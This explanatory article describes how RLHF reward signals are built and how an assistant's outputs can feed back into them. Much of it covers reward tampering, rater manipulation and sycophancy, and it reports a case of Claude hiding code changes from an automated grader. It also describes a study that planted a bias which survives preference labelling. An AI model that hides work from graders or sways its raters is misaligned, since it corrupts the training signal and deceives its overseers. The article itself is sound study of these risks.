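# Which feedback loops in assistant training let a model's influence reach its reward signal

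## How an assistant's reward signal is made

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers train the network first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate good answers, and finally to produce answers that some judge prefers. The final stage uses a reward signal, a number or a preference label that determines which responses training makes more likely. The judges read what the model writes, so a model might in principle affect its own reward. Its ability to do so depends on details of the pipeline, such as who reads which outputs and how long the judgement takes to come back.

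*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes those details unusually fully for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. The paper is old for the field, but its outline is still recognisable in what developers disclose today, and it is the easiest place to learn the parts.

### Pretraining and example answers

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually came next in a large body of text. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained the smaller of its two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion. Much of this kind of text comes from the web. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources for the company's current flagship.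 The training target at this stage is the existing text, and nobody scores the network's own writing.

Predicting text well does not make a model a good assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this gap an objective mismatch, because training rewards the model for capturing language statistics, while a user wants a particular job done. Developers cannot simply write down the user's goal and train on that, because a goal such as a funny reply has no formula.

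Supervised fine-tuning is the first remedy. People write example answers to prompts, and the network trains on them just as it trained on web text. For InstructGPT, the examples covered about 13,000 prompts. More recently, OpenAI described using ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The resulting model is the starting policy for the rest of training. A policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

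### Preference labels and the reward model

Writing a good answer is slow, and picking the better of two is much easier, so the next stage collects comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

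Most of the ranked responses came from policies that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and a minority came from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning. The contractors who ranked them were usually judging responses to prompts someone else had written. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI customers who had typed them into a test interface, and the contractors had to guess what those customers wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

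Contractors cannot rank the huge number of responses that reinforcement learning produces, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. This is a second network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number $r(x, y)$. To connect numbers with comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues used what amounts to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the chance that one item beats another:

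$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the judge prefers the first response to the second, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose that the reward model gives one response a 2 and the other a 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, and the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first is $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scale until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.)

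Training then looks for the parameters $\phi$ of the reward model that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response that won, $y_l$ the one that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. Take the same pair again. If the contractor did choose the response scored 2, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the contractor chose the other one, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training pushes the scores the opposite way with nearly three times the force.

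The formula doesn't include the reason for a choice, so a response changes the reward model in the same way whether it won because it was right or because it sounded right.

To test how well a reward model stands in for human judgment, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. So they had learned something that the contractors shared. They matched the contractors' choices about as often as the contractors matched each other's, but still got more than a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

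### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Now the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure, from human judgements to rewards to a trained policy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its usual objective as

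$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The first term is the average reward over prompts $x$ and over responses $y$ that the policy generates. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference policy that is normally the fine-tuned model from which training began. Drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

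Developers deliberately accept this drawback of the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy that moves far enough from that text will find responses that score well for bad reasons. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few answers.

If training could reach the exact optimum, each response would have a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, again with rewards of 2 and 1, the optimal policy would produce the higher-scored one $e \approx 2.7$ times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a modest gap in reward, whatever its source, can still lead to a nearly fixed pattern of behavior.

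The InstructGPT version of this stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one reward. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. DeepSeek uses group relative policy optimisation instead. Developers can also collect labels on the new policy's responses afterwards and train again.

### Direct preference optimisation

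Some pipelines have no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimal policy can be turned around, so that the reward is written in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a normalising constant that is hopeless to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the policy directly. Write $s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference policy does, on a logarithmic scale. The loss for one comparison is then

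$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to minimise the average of this loss over the dataset. It raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, and makes the largest updates where the policy currently has the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the drift penalty still applies, through the reference policy. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy generates no new responses to be judged during training. The comparisons don't have to include the policy's own outputs either, since developers often reuse public datasets of other models' responses.

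### Who judges, and when

An evaluator is the person or system that judges the responses. Four kinds are common, and they receive quite different information.

Contracted raters are people paid to compare or score responses under written instructions. Lambert, a practitioner, describes the process in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer signs with a data vendor and agrees on the instructions, and labels then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Teams use the early batches mostly for calibration and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Developers prefer raters to read responses from the current model or a closely related one, because models write differently and labels on an unrelated model's text are less useful for training. A rater therefore usually sees responses from a recent checkpoint (a saved version of the model),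 and the rater's judgments affect the policy weeks later and indirectly, through a reward model or a DPO dataset.

In some data-collection interfaces, including an early one from Anthropic, the rater also converses with the model, then picks between two replies to their own message. Lambert reports that the researcher John Schulman raised the question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers. The worry is sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the person's interests, because a rater who has just stated an opinion is poorly placed to mark down a reply that endorses it.

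Users always judge the released model, in their own conversations and without instructions, through a thumbs-up, a choice between two replies, or a return the next day. Lambert notes that some applications train future models on this feedback and others only use it to compare models. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, chats can be used in training when a user has sent feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or has otherwise given permission. The summary does not state whether the thumbs rating itself is ever used as a reward, which is different from using the chat as text. OpenAI has acknowledged that one 2025 update used thumbs data as a reward signal. A user's judgement can't affect the model until the next round of training. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so the delay was probably weeks or months.

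During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses as the policy generates them, and those scores are used in the next policy update. In the basic pipeline, no person looks at those responses, and the reward model stays fixed while scoring them.

Judge models are language models that developers prompt or train to score outputs. A common method now divides quality into a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge receives a question, a response and one criterion, and predicts whether the response meets it. The researchers used yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o both to fine-tune small judges and to evaluate them. A judge trained this way learns to reproduce another model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

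The criteria may also come from a model. For *RankBuffer* (2026), researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each prompt with seven responses ranked by quality and had it write three to five criteria, weighted from 1 to 5. They did this before reinforcement learning began and didn't change the criteria afterwards. A judge's verdict can reach the policy immediately, as in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where a large Qwen model scored outputs against rubrics during reinforcement learning. It can also reach the policy later, if developers use the judge to label comparisons and then train a reward model on the labels.

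Some rewards don't need an evaluator with preferences that a model could sway. A program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether a poem obeys a stated constraint. A model can still fool an automated grader, though. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated system that graded its work.

### Mixed signals and unpublished weights

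Production models rarely learn from a single evaluator. OpenAI says it considers several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published behaviour rules and whether users like the answer, and that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the final behaviour. It does not give the weights. This is a serious gap for outsiders because, if users reward a flattering answer and another signal penalises it, the weights determine whether training produces more flattery or less.

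DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, using reward models suited to that field. It then trains one final model to imitate the experts' output probabilities. A judgement of an expert's answer therefore influences the final model, which did not write that answer.

Others disclose less. Anthropic says only that it turned the pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5 into an assistant through "substantial post-training" aimed at the values in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes an earlier Anthropic document that lists labelling services, paid contractors and consenting users as data sources but doesn't give their proportions. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era,"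 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra is the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant part in supervising training. "Supervising" could mean scoring responses, but it could also mean filtering data or watching the run for faults. Outsiders therefore infer much of what they believe about production pipelines from research papers and occasional accounts of something going wrong.

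In all the stages above, the evaluator influences the reward, and the reward influences the policy. But contractors and users read the policy's responses, sometimes day after day, and reward models and judge models often train on text written by the policy or a related model. Can an output change the evaluator, or the data the evaluator learns from, and so change the reward that later trains the same model or its successor?

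## What it takes for a model's influence to reach its own reward

A response can affect the reward signal by three routes, two of which appear in this example. A contracted rater scores an assistant's answers to tax questions. One answer is wrong, but its confident tone persuades her and she gives it a high score. This is direct influence, where a response sways the rater's judgement of that same response. After a month of confident answers, she has come to expect them, and she marks down a careful answer that she would once have liked. The earlier answers have had a carried-over influence, meaning that they changed the evaluator in a lasting way that alters later judgements.

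In data influence, the model's outputs become the data from which a reward model, a judge model or a successor learns. This doesn't require any change in the person who scores the outputs. For example, a developer might train a new reward model on answers she has scored, all written by the same assistant. The reward model then learns a lot about that assistant's habits and little about any other way of answering.

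A score should depend on the response, so it would be odd to count every score as influence. Direct influence begins when a response raises its score by some means other than being better, but carried-over and data influence can begin with good responses.

### Four questions for any pipeline

A closed loop is a complete causal path from a model's output, through an evaluator or a dataset, to the reward that trains the same model or its successor. Four questions settle whether a pipeline contains such a loop and whether training rewards its use:

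1. Does the output reach the evaluator, or the data from which the evaluator learns?
2. Does the change last until a later judgement?
3. Does that judgement train the same model or its successor?
4. Does the training algorithm credit the earlier output with the later reward?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the model's influence doesn't reach its reward. An answer may change a user a great deal, but if he never rates anything, he isn't an evaluator and the first condition fails. The second fails if a rater's taste shifts but shifts back before the next batch of labels. The third fails, at least for the model that changed her, if she moves to another vendor and rates a competitor's model instead. A no to the fourth question doesn't break the path, because a loop can close without the algorithm giving the earlier output any credit for it.

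Direct influence makes a very short loop because the response sways the same judgement that sets its reward. The influence doesn't have to outlast that judgement, and the reward automatically goes to the response that had the influence. The developer still has to train on the judgement, so a rating used only to compare finished models doesn't complete the loop.

These four questions combine three lines of work and don't appear in this order in any single paper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) shows the causal paths by which an action can change how later actions are scored. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) separates the existence of an incentive from a learner's ability to discover it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll,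 Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how such incentives depend on the number of steps over which a learner adds up its rewards.

### Feedback tampering in a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for a reward and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. The agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. The term describes what would increase the agent's reward, regardless of what goes on inside the system.

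In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world and a fixed function turns that state into a reward. Everitt and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Write $\Theta_t$ for its parameters at time $t$, $S_t$ for the state and $A_t$ for the action. The reward the agent receives is then

$$R_t = R(S_t;\, \Theta_t)$$

and the next parameters $\Theta_{t+1}$ depend on the current ones, on the state, on the agent's action, and on the parameters $\Theta_*$ that the designers intended. For an assistant, one can read $\Theta_t$ as the raters' current standards or as the weights of the current reward model.

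An action can affect the next reward by two paths. The first, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, runs through the state of the world, as when an agent earns a reward by doing its job. The second, $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, runs through the reward function. When human feedback trains or updates that function, an agent improperly influencing the process is known as feedback tampering.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. A user stands on one tile and corrects the function whenever the agent passes. Two other tiles hold the reward settings for rocks and diamonds, and stepping on a tile flips its setting between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises its reward sets both to +1 and then delivers everything. If the grid holds one diamond and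 two rocks, this earns 3 per time step, while an agent that leaves the settings alone earns 1 for the diamond under the corrected function.

The agent can also tamper by walking around the user, which prevents the correction. Feedback tampering therefore includes keeping evaluators from learning something, as well as teaching them something false.

Under the definition, an agent tampers when its influence on the evaluator breaks a condition that the designers assume will hold, such as "the agent does not avoid the user". Some influence on the evaluator isn't tampering. For example, a rater might learn some tax law from a model's correct answer and then catch mistakes she used to miss. The model has changed her scoring, but most developers would welcome the change. A causal diagram shows this influence with the same arrow as tampering.

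A diagram can also only rule things out. If no directed path runs from the action through $\Theta$ to a reward, then changing $\Theta$ cannot be an instrumental goal. If a path does exist, the effect along it might still be zero, since a rater can read many answers without changing her mind. Similarly, a "no" to any of the first three questions is conclusive, but three yeses don't establish the size of the effect.

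The analysis covers agents that learn while acting in the environment where the rewards arise. Everitt and colleagues expected many of the results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases, but left the details to later work. Most of the difficulty with assistants is in those details, because developers collect labels, train reward models and update policies at different times. At the time, Everitt and colleagues thought that most reinforcement learning agents were incapable of serious tampering. The closest real case they gave was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more likes.

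### Incentives that exist but stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues study auto-induced distributional shift, a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a news recommender that shows inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, which changes who uses the service, or it may change what a given reader likes to click on.

Both kinds of shift can occur among an assistant's evaluators. If a chatty style drives away users who dislike chat, the thumbs-up rate for chatty answers will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. This still counts as carried-over influence if we treat the whole user base as the evaluator. It is easy to miss because a survey of the remaining users would find no change in their tastes.

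Auto-induced shift can also be the purpose of a system. A collision-warning device is meant to make its own predictions false by prompting drivers to avoid the crashes it predicts.

The most useful part of the paper here is its three distinctions about incentives. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance, and *absent* otherwise. It is *revealed* to a learner that would, with enough capacity and training, come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour, and *eschews* it otherwise.

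Suppose a recommender earns its reward by predicting clicks, and some readers are hard to predict. The recommender then has an incentive to drive those readers away. A one-step learner credits each output only with the reward given to that output, so it misses the benefit of driving them away and the incentive stays hidden. If the developer adds a second layer of training that compares whole runs, the benefit shows up in the comparison, which reveals the incentive. The recommender may still not pursue it, perhaps because it cannot work out which stories put people off.

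The four questions correspond fairly closely to these terms. The first three are about whether the system has a path along which an incentive could run. For the incentive to be present, the change must also raise the reward. It might not, since a rater who reads flattery every day may tire of it. The fourth question is whether the incentive is revealed. Finding out whether the model pursues the incentive requires observing its behavior.

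It is hard to tell from a model's behavior alone whether an incentive is hidden or is revealed but not pursued. If a model doesn't cultivate its raters, the algorithm may be unable to reward it for doing so, or the model may not have trained for long enough. Only the first explanation would necessarily hold for a more capable model under the same algorithm. Krueger and colleagues therefore built very simple test environments and found that some nominally one-step learners still pursued long-term incentives.

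Hiding an incentive also does not forbid the behaviour. A learner with no revealed incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident or by giving them good arguments.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that a system's incentives depend on how much power it has over people. Its reward usually depends on what people do, so it will often have an incentive to influence them if it can do so easily, but it gains nothing by trying if it barely can. The same pipeline that was harmless with a weak model may therefore give a persuasive one an incentive to influence its users.

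The same paper warns against the reverse inference, from manipulative behaviour to a training incentive. Language models learn from internet text, which contains plenty of manipulation, so a flattering or manipulative answer may be an imitation of that text. On its own, such an answer is weak evidence that a loop has rewarded the behaviour.

### Rewards that change as people change

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives the problem a general form. Reinforcement learning usually describes its task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds a variable for the person who judges:

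$$M = \langle \mathcal{S},\, \Theta,\, \mathcal{A},\, \mathcal{T},\, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a possible cognitive state of the person, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. The transition rule $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change both the world and the evaluator. The same action in the same state can earn very different rewards under $R_\theta$ and $R_{\theta'}$.

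Once the judge can change, "maximise the reward" no longer defines a single task, since somebody has to decide which version of the person does the judging. One choice is to let the person judge each step as they are at that step, and to add up the results over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$U_{\mathrm{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. In their main example, a system can either expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before any exposure, Bob rates being exposed at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing earns 0, exposing him at every step earns a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$ over $H$ steps. This total is positive when $H$ is greater than 2, so the best policy by this measure is then to convert Bob, even though he objected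 at the outset.

A one-step learner would leave the natural Bob alone. But if Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, it will give him conspiracy theories from then on, because each one now earns +100 immediately.

The result also depends on when the person judges. If Bob scores an exposure only after it has changed him, he gives it +100, and converting him is optimal even with a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF can resemble this arrangement, because a rater reads the whole answer before judging it and each word may shift her view as she reads. This is a formal model of direct influence, in which flattery, an air of authority or a well-placed omission can sway the rater before she picks a winner. The comparison assumes that each rater returns to the same starting state before reading the next answer, and carried-over influence occurs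 when she does not.

The paper also notes that when a rater scores a conversation between the assistant and someone else, the reward depends on the rater, so any direct incentive is to influence the rater. What happens to the person in the conversation affects the reward only to the extent that the rater cares about it.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons make a system safer. Some advised keeping horizons short, while others gave examples of influence that occurred at a horizon of one step or disappeared when the horizon grew. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

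A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult idea or making them dependent on a product takes ten steps, a learner with five-step episodes can't carry out the whole sequence in training and so can't receive a reward for it.

A longer horizon also makes influence more worthwhile, because changing someone usually lowers reward at first and the system has more time to earn it back. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple class of cases, with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that the system can cause but not reverse. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the long run after the change than any policy can earn without it, then for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will make the change. Even a small gain per step eventually exceeds the one-time loss, because the gain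 recurs.

But a longer horizon can also lead a system to avoid influence that lowers its later reward. In the paper's clickbait example, a user responds well to a misleading headline today, then becomes disillusioned and rates everything lower. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead chooses the news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The user's disillusionment isn't a means to reward, since it only lowers the system's later scores. Carroll and colleagues still count it as influence because their definition compares how people change under the system with how they would have changed if it had done nothing, and so includes side effects.

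These effects can combine. In one constructed case, the influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five steps, and optimal from six to fifteen. From sixteen steps onwards it is suboptimal again, because the rewards it brings keep shrinking. No horizon removes every kind of influence, and shortening the horizon to prevent one kind may cause another.

### One-step learners that look ahead by accident

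The horizon of a real system can be hard to identify. Much of RLHF looks short-sighted if one treats each reply as a single action, but an appendix to Carroll and colleagues' paper describes how such a system can end up optimising for the long term.

Take a recommender that always shows the video with the highest predicted value. If the value is the chance of an immediate click, the recommender is short-sighted. But developers may prefer a longer-term measure, such as the total time that a viewer spends watching in a session, which YouTube used in 2016. The system then works as a cycle:

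1. A predictor estimates $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, the watch time that will follow if the system shows video $a$ to a viewer in situation $s$.
2. The system shows the video with the highest estimate, without any planning.
3. The developer records how long viewers stayed, retrains the predictor on those records and deploys the system again.

The watch time that follows a video depends partly on what the system shows next, so the retrained predictor estimates how good each video is as the start of a sequence under the system's current policy. Choosing the video with the highest estimate improves that policy, and the next round of records comes from the improved version. In reinforcement learning, this is called policy iteration. With accurate estimates, it converges to the policy that full long-term reinforcement learning would find. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the horizon of such a system is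 best thought of as the longest horizon among the metrics it optimises.

They caution that accurate estimates are hard to get, that users and content change between rounds, and that real recommenders filter and reorder their suggestions in ways the argument doesn't cover. Nobody had yet measured how much these complications weaken the effect.

The argument also applies to assistants when a label measures more than the response it is attached to. A label that records whether the user returns the next day has a longer horizon than a thumbs-up given immediately after an answer, because the answer may have changed how the user feels about the product, and the label would reflect that change. Answering the fourth question therefore requires checking both what the label measures and the algorithm's stated horizon.

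### Two styles and two rounds

A small invented example can separate a closed loop from credit for using it. An assistant can answer in either of two styles, and raters judge it in two rounds. Style A wins approval from 0.50 of raters in each round, whatever they have seen before. Style B wins 0.45 from raters who are new to it and 0.70 from raters who have already seen it. The four possible sequences earn these rewards:

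| Round one | Round two | Approval in each round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A | B | 0.50 + 0.45 | 0.95 |
| B | A | 0.45 + 0.50 | 0.95 |
| B | B | 0.45 + 0.70 | 1.15 |

A one-step learner compares 0.50 for A with 0.45 for B in the first round and picks A. Because the raters don't see B, their taste doesn't change, and the learner picks A again in the second round. A learner with credit over both rounds compares totals of 1.00 for A and 1.15 for B and picks B, which loses 0.05 in the first round but gains 0.20 in the second. It still picks B if it discounts the second round, as long as that round counts for more than a quarter as much as the first ($0.45 + 0.70w > 0.50 + 0.50w$ when $w > 0.25$).

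If the one-step learner explores, as training algorithms generally must, it samples both styles in round one, and some of the raters see B. If a share $p$ of the raters in round two have seen B, its average approval is $0.45 + 0.25p$, which passes 0.50 once $p$ exceeds 0.2. If all of them have seen it, B's approval is 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the other style, and the learner switches to B.

The loop closed in this last case because the model's output lastingly changed the raters, and their changed judgements then trained the same model. The model drifted as a result, but the algorithm never credited the early B answers with the later approval they made possible.

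The drifting learner and the forward-looking one both end with B, so an observer who saw only the final policy couldn't tell them apart. The forward-looking learner accepts lower approval now in order to change the raters, and a more capable version could search for better ways of changing them. The drifting learner never does this. It depends on exploration, or on styles that happen to be popular from the start, to expose the raters to something new. But if raters see many styles, the learner will still drift toward the ones they come to like more with exposure and away from the ones they tire of, much as it would if someone had planned it.

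The timing of updates can make the difference even less clear. Suppose the developer shows both styles in both rounds and updates the model only afterwards, on the pooled labels. B's average is then $(0.45 + 0.70)/2 = 0.575$, against 0.50 for A. A learner that credits each response only with its own score will now move towards B. Although no individual answer has received credit for a later reward, the style has, because its average includes scores from raters whom earlier answers in that style had won over. Krueger and colleagues traced one of their failures to a similar correlation between a learner's current action and the situation its past actions had produced.

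### Exploiting an error and changing the evaluator

A model can raise its reward without changing any evaluator by finding responses that an imperfect reward model overrates. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering with the reward process. In the grid world, an agent is gaming if it delivers rocks because the initial reward function mistakenly rewards them, and tampering if it changes that function by flipping the setting for rocks.

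Direct influence is often closer to the first case. If a rater is always swayed by a confident tone, the hundredth confident answer exploits the same weakness as the first, and her rule for turning answers into scores doesn't change. Carried-over influence changes the rule, and so does data influence when the evaluator is a reward model that the developer retrains on the new data.

The distinction affects what new labels can fix. If only the reward model is wrong, new labels on the responses it overrates can correct it. If the raters themselves have changed, their new labels will reflect the change, and retraining will carry it into the next reward model. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about Bob, who after his conversion will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories no matter how often the developer consults him.

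A fixed evaluator doesn't protect people from a model's influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developer learns a user's preferences once, then uses them to reward the chatbot in simulated conversations. If the user approved of unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot may encourage those patterns after release, and the user may change for the worse. This harm is serious, but it doesn't create a feedback loop, because the reward function is frozen and the change in the user can't affect it.

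Approval can rise because the assistant has found an existing taste or weakness in its raters, or because the raters have changed. A better test than rising approval is to have different raters judge the same saved responses. In the two-style example, suppose experienced raters approve of B 70% of the time. If new raters do too, the taste or weakness was already there. If new raters approve of B only 45% of the time, the experienced raters have changed. The assistant may not be the cause, though, since raters also change through practice, revised instructions and their use of other products. To attribute the change to the assistant, the developer would need a comparison group that did the same job over the same period without seeing style B.

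## Contracted raters whose labels are collected once

Suppose a developer buys one batch of comparisons from contracted raters in March, closes the dataset, and trains a policy on it in April, either through a reward model or directly with DPO. The policy's outputs cannot change the March labels or the rewards that depend on them, even if the policy becomes very persuasive by May or the raters use the released product and form new ideas about what a good answer is.

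The policy can't influence its reward through the raters because they finish labeling before its training begins. This protection doesn't depend on careful raters or a weak policy. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, a path from the policy through the raters to its reward would have to run backwards in time, so changing the raters can't be an instrumental goal for the policy. The protection ends if the developer collects more labels from the raters or retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs.

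### Who wrote the responses

Even when labels are collected once, the raters are usually comparing text written by an earlier version of the same model, as in the comparisons Ouyang and colleagues collected for InstructGPT. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, trained its reward model largely on samples from a single policy, with contractors from Scale AI picking the best of four. The paper also warned against using the same contractors to judge the finished model, because training gives a model an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

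The earlier checkpoint can affect its successor in two ways. The first is direct influence, where raters prefer a confident wrong answer and that label goes into the dataset. The second is data influence, which can occur even if every rater judges well, because raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. If the checkpoint never writes a short answer, no label records whether raters would have liked one. If its careful answers are always long, the labels favour length along with care.

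A developer can avoid this by using comparisons between other models' responses, which many public datasets provide. The policy and its predecessors then have no influence on the labels, but the policy may still pick up the habits of unrelated models through them.

### A bias that comes with quality

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to show how far data influence can go. They define alignment tampering as a model influencing its own preference dataset so that RLHF reinforces unwanted behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to give good answers that kept mentioning "AI" whatever the question, and poor answers that didn't. The word is a harmless stand-in for a bias a developer would care about. The model paired the word with good answers mainly on prompts containing a certain common phrase, so initially only 19.4% of its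 answers to a general set of prompts used the word.

The researchers then ran an ordinary pipeline. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. The word appeared only in the best answer in 41.21% of the pairs and only in the worst answer in 0.12%.

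Given two versions of much the same answer, GPT-4.1 picked the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the version with the word higher in 76.9% of similar test pairs.

A simplified reward model shows how this can happen. Suppose it adds $w_q$ to the score of a good answer and $w_b$ to the score of an answer that contains the word. When a good answer with the word beats a poor answer without it, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that choice a probability of

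$$\sigma(w_q + w_b)$$

Weights of 2 and 0 fit the choice exactly as well as weights of 1 and 1, because the formula contains only their sum. To distinguish them, the reward model needs pairs in which the better answer isn't the only one with the word. Just over half the pairs in the dataset didn't contain the word at all, so they provided information about quality alone. But the dataset had almost no pairs in which an answer with the word lost to one without it, and those are the pairs that would have pushed $w_b$ down.

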